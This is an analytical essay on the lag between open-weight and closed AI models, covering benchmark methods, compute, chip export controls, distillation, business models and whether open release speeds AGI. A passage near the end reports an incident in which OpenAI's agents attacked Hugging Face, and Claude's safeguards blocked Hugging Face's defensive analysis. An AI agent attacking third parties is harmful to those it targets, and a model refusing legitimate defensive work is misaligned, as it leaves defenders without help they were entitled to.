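Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag closed ones in general ability depends on its rule for when a model has caught up. Its index scores are uncertain, so it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag is four months under this rule, and six months if the open-weight model must have the higher index score.

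The estimated lag for a given model can also depend on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, 9.8 months behind closed models on Artificial Analysis's main index, where it scored level with Claude 3 Opus. On Epoch AI's index, it scored well above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed model to beat it had come out only three and a half months earlier.

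Tests chosen by a model's own developer are even less trustworthy. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that its developer, Moonshot, published, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Public tests probably make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. Any developer can train a model for a well-known test, but Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. One comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Part of that difference may come from how the models are tested. To keep private questions from a Chinese developer, testers often run its model on another company's servers, where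 small software faults can lower the score.

Artificial Analysis has moved its main index toward private tests. In July 2026, the index scored Kimi K3 at 57, three points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, the company added more private test sets "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 has nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a combined 20% of the score to two tests with private tasks, one on long office projects and one on automating business software. Another 10% comes from physics problems that an official server marks, and at least 15% still comes from public tests.

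Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 points on the new version and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. This 18-point gap can't be compared directly with the three-point gap in July, because the tests changed and both companies released new models. But it does suggest that Raschka's figure of 64 days would be too short for difficult office work and science.

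All these measures leave out models that companies have built but not released, such as the OpenAI model that was better at mathematics than Astra. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open-weight model that takes two months to match the public version is five months behind. Open developers also hold models back, but closed companies have more reasons to do so, including safety. The lag behind unreleased models matters more for the race to build AGI, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

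### Is the lag shrinking?

Open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity has shortened from the six to ten months that AISI found for most of 2025, according to The Decoder. Their lag in general ability may have grown slightly. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, compared with four months in early 2026.

Cloutier and colleagues think the lag moves in cycles. They divide the history of language models into three eras, in which progress came from scaling, then reasoning, then agents. At the start of each era a closed company jumps ahead, and others work out what it did. By their measurements, open developers took half as long in each new era as in the one before to match the closed model that began it. This fits Epoch AI's results, because the closed companies have usually released better models by the time the others match that first one.

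### Following with far less computing power

Developers of open models have followed the leading closed ones with surprisingly little computation. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, which labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training computation (GPT-4 = 1) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 1 | 126.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | 1.8 | 129.1 |
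| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open | 0.17 | 139.9 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 24 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 3.1 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 0.28 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with about 1/86 of the computation. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of computation for its score, but even GPT-5 used about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Developers who follow the leader save computation by avoiding its failed experiments and using methods that others have published. They may also learn directly from the leader's model.

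A chip shortage can still hold back developers of open models, because they need computing power for their own experiments and for serving customers. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips there. Chinese companies got around this partly by renting processors in other Asian countries, until the US Department of Commerce tightened the rules on these rentals in 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has delayed releases as a result.

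DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. It would take about 18 to 25 Huawei chips to match one Rubin's computing speed, and about five to match its memory speed. China could make up for some of this gap by using more chips, but that would require more electricity and more work on software.

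Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. It names no source for the figure, and Moonshot's lag of 64 days in November is evidence against it. But Moonshot may have done much of Kimi's training before the restrictions took effect, so the models of 2027 will be a better test.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, has become much more useful since Alpaca. DeepSeek showed this when it released R1 along with several smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. Another model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distillation, scored 47%. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a model can't gain marks by copying another model's style.

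This is consistent with Gudibande and colleagues, who also found that imitation works on tasks like those in the training data. Developers now start from much better pretrained models and can copy whole chains of reasoning, from which a model learns a method as well as an answer.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, too few to explain much of its progress unless DeepSeek chose them very well. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their gains come from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

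Closed companies have made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning or showing only a summary, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences. The Information reported that DeepSeek was struggling with such obstacles. If open models fall further behind while Chinese companies' supply of chips stays about the same, distillation was probably a large part of how they had kept up. But restrictions on distillation and chips are tightening together, which will make their effects hard to separate.

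Distillation is also more useful for following a leading model than for overtaking it, because a model trained only on another's answers has no source for abilities the other lacks. To overtake the leading model, a developer needs its own reinforcement learning or better pretraining, and both take computing power.

### Who pays for free models

A company that publishes its model's weights gives up much of the income the model could earn, because under many open licences other companies can run it for customers and owe the developer nothing. Cloutier and colleagues report that one company that hosts open-weight models, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's API had handled in March, five months earlier.

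Companies publish weights for commercial reasons. Amazon can profit from a free model that increases demand for the computing power it sells. A newer company such as Moonshot gains a reputation and users abroad, some of whom will pay for its own service. These reasons can weaken as training gets more expensive or as a company starts to lead. Meta, which had funded all the open Llama models, kept its flagship Muse Spark closed in April 2026, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max. How far open models lag behind closed ones therefore depends on a few companies' business plans as well as their technical ability.

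Downloading a leading model is also much easier than running one. Ergo has about a trillion parameters and needs roughly a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. Models that fit on a personal computer are much weaker. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B scores 20 on the index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year.

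### Training across many sites

Groups without a large data centre can pool processors at many sites, but slow connections between the sites are a serious obstacle. In ordinary training, all the processors share their updates after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at four bytes each, an update is 40 gigabytes, which takes 320 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit a second.

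The American company Prime Intellect reduced this communication time for INTELLECT-1, a model of that size finished in November 2024. Each site trained alone for about 100 steps before sharing its changes, and the software shrank each number from four bytes to one. Sending an update at the same connection speed then takes 80 seconds per 100 steps, or 0.8 seconds per step, which is 1/400 of the earlier time. The run used up to 112 processors on three continents and a trillion tokens of text. Training took about 6 × 10²² operations, or 1/350 of the number used to train GPT-4.

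Covenant-72B, which a group of contributors trained over the internet and released in early 2026, was about eight times larger. Training its 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 1/44 of the computation used for GPT-4 and perhaps a thousandth of that used for Grok 4.

Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better, because most of them only have to generate attempts at problems and send back the text. Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in May 2025, starting from an existing Alibaba model. For the stronger INTELLECT-3, it went back to a single cluster of 512 processors and started from one of Z.ai's open-weight models. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 processors. Pooled training works, but so far only at a scale that the leading companies passed years ago.

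### Fully open models are further behind

The developers of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek publish research papers but not their full training data. Projects that publish everything are further behind the leading closed models. The Allen Institute for AI said in March 2025 that Olmo 2 32B was the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of academic tests. By then, OpenAI had offered GPT-3.5 Turbo for two years, and DeepSeek-R1 was already out. The institute's Olmo 3, released that November, came close to an Alibaba model of the same size released in April, and was trained on about a sixth as much text.

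Lack of computing power is only part of the reason. Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, yet Apertus's developers compared it with Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024. They had left out websites whose owners objected to AI training, and had done much less reinforcement learning than DeepSeek. A company that keeps its data secret can use more of the web and other models' answers than a project that publishes its data and has to be able to defend every source. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai stopped releasing their weights, the remaining open models would probably lag the leading closed ones by a year or more, instead of a few months.

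## Whether open development brings AGI nearer

Developers of open models mostly follow the leading closed developers, but they may also affect how fast those developers move. Closed models draw a good deal on published research, including OpenAI's own. OpenAI described GPT-3's size and training data in some detail in 2020, but published almost no such details about GPT-4.

### Why OpenAI kept GPT-4's methods secret

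In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training computation, data and methods. It planned to share more with outside advisers, who would help it weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that competition was the more important reason at the time, but he expected this to change as models became more capable (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others. Sutskever now said of that approach, "Flat out, we were wrong", arguing that it makes no sense to give away something as powerful as AGI.

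A month later, in a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said he thought releasing weaker models was a great thing because it keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. But he said releasing models would become obviously irresponsible somewhere on the way to one that could set up a biological research laboratory on request, doing the paperwork, renting the space and hiring the technicians by itself.

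Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI objected that without knowing GPT-4's training data, nobody could judge where it would fail. He said he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. Sutskever conceded that if more people could study the models, they would learn more about them. Sutskever's account suggests that competition was enough to explain the secrecy in 2023, so the secrecy is poor evidence that GPT-4 was dangerous.

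### A public laboratory for open models

LAION, a German non-profit that had built the dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, responded two weeks after GPT-4's release with *PETITION FOR KEEPING UP THE PROGRESS TEMPO ON AI RESEARCH* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). LAION asked governments to build a public computing centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many countries fund jointly. The centre would have at least 100,000 advanced processors and would make its models open source. Researchers would do the riskiest work in laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology.

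LAION opposed the call for a pause published a week earlier, arguing that companies and governments would carry on "in the dark" while public research fell behind. Smith (2023), in *'Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI'*, quotes LAION's founder as saying that models would get more powerful anyway, so citizens and researchers should keep pace. If he was right, the centre would have had more effect on who had powerful AI than on when it arrived. But it would also have added another large developer racing to match GPT-4, making any pause harder to agree on.

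The petition got 3,627 signatures, about an eighth as many as the pause letter. Its page on a petition website, *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), lists it as failed and never submitted, although it also gives a submission date in June 2023.

The idea has survived in a different form. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. She called the scheme "akin to a CERN for AI", according to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*. The Commission promised "open, collaborative development" of the most complex models in *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

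In July 2026, the European Union opened a call for tenders for up to seven AI gigafactories, three of them with at least 100,000 processors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the headline €30 billion is a firm EU commitment, with industry paying most of the rest. Public bodies will buy computing time from the private consortia that run the sites, which is quite different from a public laboratory that trains and publishes its own models. *CERN for AI*, a later proposal from the think tank CFG, also recommends only an "adaptive approach to open source".

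Location could be a problem too. LAION's scientific director, Jenia Jitsev, said that training a model the size of GPT-4 required one powerful machine in one place, because connections between sites were too slow. Heise's *Top researchers on the AI Act* reports that another researcher, Bernhard Schölkopf, doubted that European countries would quickly agree on a site. The tender avoids the need to agree on one site by allowing a project to spread across several countries, but that may make the project less suitable for the largest training runs.

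EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists extended deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Construction should start in 2027, and each site has up to 18 months after its contract is signed to begin operating, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The first sites may therefore open around 2028, with about as many processors as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Europe's public effort is unlikely to bring the first AGI nearer if AGI is only a few years away.

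### How published methods spread

Open development could bring AGI nearer in some ways and delay it in others. Researchers have measured some of its effects, such as how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on the overall pace of progress.

The best-documented benefit is that more people can use and improve a method once its inventors publish it. GPT-4, for example, is a Transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers described in 2017, along with code that anyone could use. As a Transformer processes a token, it calculates how relevant the other available tokens are and draws mostly on the relevant ones. Earlier networks had to read a text one token after another, but a Transformer can process a whole training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. OpenAI adopted the design for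 its first GPT model in 2018. It also cites published work for reinforcement learning from human feedback and for the form of the scaling law it used to forecast GPT-4's error.

Open research therefore clearly helped to produce GPT-4. The number of years it saved is much harder to estimate, because someone else might have invented a similar design if Google had kept the Transformer secret.

Suppose each of five companies finds one improvement a year that cuts the cost of training by 20%. After a year, a company that uses only its own improvement pays 80% of the original cost. If all five publish and the improvements work together, every company pays 33% (0.8⁵). The difference is an upper limit on the benefit of sharing, since companies often discover the same things and staff who change jobs take ideas with them. A company that expects to give its discoveries away may also spend less looking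 for them.

Weights alone are very useful for building products, but they reveal less about how to train a better model than a published method like Google's does. DeepSeek's paper on R1 was therefore probably more useful to closed rivals than the model's weights were, but those rivals no longer describe their training in enough detail for outsiders to see what they adopted.

### Pressure on the leaders, and on their income

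Competition from cheap open models could make the leading companies move faster. After R1 came out in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. According to The Decoder, he also told Reddit users that the company would keep making better models but would have "less of a lead" than before. Releasing a finished model early does not bring AGI nearer. Competition would do so only if it made companies do more research or take more risks in training, and Altman's remarks are weak evidence of either.

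The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 was at least as strong. The model "rattled Silicon Valley" by approaching American performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Yet this pressure did not stop OpenAI from announcing its two-week training halt the following month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also probably be racing without Kimi, because they have closed rivals much nearer behind them than any open developer.

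The same cheap models could delay AGI by taking customers from the companies that spend most on the next step towards it. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that models will become interchangeable goods with very low profit margins, though they consider the outlook for the leading companies less bleak. Some customers want to pay less. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that in July 2026 a group representing 179 start-ups told the White House that their commercial survival depended on access to foreign open-weight models. Alex Karp, who heads the software company Palantir, complained that charging businesses by the token had "gone completely wrong". Palantir was then building custom open-weight models with Nvidia, so he had something to gain from the complaint.

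So far, the leaders' sales have multiplied while open models improved. Sales might have grown faster without that competition, but there is no direct way to measure the difference.

A loss of income might slow a company less than it seems. If training computation grows fourfold a year, a company that permanently has half as much to spend reaches each level of computation only six months later, because computation doubles in that time (4^0.5 = 2). If computation grows only 1.5-fold a year after 2030, the same cut delays the company by about 1.7 years (log 2/log 1.5). The delay would be longer if investors lost confidence and growth slowed.

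### Checking what closed companies claim

Open-weight models also let outsiders investigate questions that closed companies would otherwise answer for themselves. One is whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it already has. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared open-weight models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models solved more when allowed many attempts at each problem. This suggests that the training mostly made existing solutions more likely.

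Researchers at Nvidia soon got a different result. When they trained a small open model for much longer, it solved some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. Together, the two results suggest that the amount of training matters. They may not apply to the largest closed models, and outside researchers still can't examine GPT-4's training. Such work could bring AGI nearer by showing developers what to try next, or delay it by discouraging investment in a method that doesn't work, but both effects are conjecture.

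The evidence suggests that published methods have brought AGI nearer, while publishing weights could either speed up or delay its arrival. Releasing weights has a much clearer effect on who can use a given level of AI once it exists.

### Should AGI itself be open?

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, said the company aimed to build general intelligence and release it as open source "responsibly". He argued that open models would let developers avoid depending on a rival's closed system. A few months later he said Meta would stop releasing its models if their abilities changed in a way that made releasing them irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. In April 2026 Meta kept its flagship model, Muse Spark, closed. Zuckerberg's statements had always allowed for this,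 which is one reason not to rely on any company's promise of open AGI.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. On 31 January 2025, Altman said the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter wasn't its top priority. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later it released the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model, so its support for open models did not extend to its best one.

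LeCun has long argued that people will get most of their information through AI assistants, and that a few companies should not control all of those assistants. This is a good argument for having several capable open models, but a weaker one for releasing AGI, because a system that can inform people from every culture may also be able to help any of them build a weapon. LeCun worries less about this risk partly because he doesn't think language models will lead to AGI.

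Jie Tang founded the Chinese developer Z.ai, which has released strong open-weight models. Yet he told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening, since many of the best American models were closed. If so, open release alone is not enough to prevent a few companies from leading.

The dispute became political after Kimi K3, when the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition and give customers control of their own data. They concede that a developer can't control a model after release, but say defenders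 need models as capable as the attackers'. They also think relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

An incident that month partly supports the claim about defence. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards didn't distinguish this defensive work from an attack. It then contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. One incident doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. OpenAI could also cut off its own agents, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model.

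Many signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI do sell such access, but signing did not oblige them to release anything. LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* reports that a week before the letter, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, warned that open weights could slow the economy and that nobody could govern them after release.

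Anthropic was the only leading developer of closed models that did not sign. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei said the company had never asked for a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries that developers can't withdraw released weights and that safeguards on them are very hard to enforce. But he thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

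Amodei also doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He fears that someone with a capable model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Nvidia replies, in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), that the risk of misuse is not unique to open models. That is true, but only a closed developer can withdraw a model when something goes wrong.

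Critics note that Amodei's three measures would also protect Anthropic's business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says the company has been left alone to defend a business model that Google and OpenAI share. Testing is justified whoever benefits from it, but the tests have to allow for what users may do after release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that it still fell short of the company's "High" risk level. For an open model, this kind of test is much more informative than a test of the version the developer intends to publish, but it may still miss retraining methods invented later.

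### How long one developer could hold AGI alone

If a closed company releases the first AGI and open-weight models still lag by three to nine months, anyone with enough computing power could run an equally capable system within nine months of the release. The company would probably lose its monopoly sooner, because its closed rivals are closer behind. The open-model lag therefore mainly affects how long a few companies, rather than one, have AGI to themselves. Governments would have three to nine months from the release to prepare for AGI that anyone could download.

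The leading developer would keep improving its systems while open models caught up. If the time horizon of those systems kept doubling every four months, then by the time an open model matched the first AGI, the leader's newest system could handle tasks 1.7 to 4.8 times as long as the first AGI could.

The lag could also be much longer for AGI than for earlier models. A year of internal use before release would put the leader 15 to 21 months ahead of open developers. Self-improvement could widen the lead. Suppose open developers start six months behind, and the leader alone works at twice the old pace for a year and then reaches AGI. Open developers would need another 18 months at the old pace to match it. Chip controls could slow them further, and the companies that now give away their best models could stop. On the other hand, someone could steal the leader's weights and publish them, as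 happened with LLaMA, which would eliminate the lag.

Even if an AGI's weights were public, how much work an organization could get from it would also depend on how many processors the organization had. A company with 100,000 processors could run far more copies than a university with 100, so it could keep most of the economic advantage long after the weights were released.

A pause by the closed companies could delay AGI by far longer than the three to nine months by which open developers trail them. That lag is the time open developers take to match a model that already exists. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American leaders, but not level with them. If the leaders stopped short of AGI, open developers would soon catch up, but they would then have to make the remaining discoveries themselves, with much less computing power.
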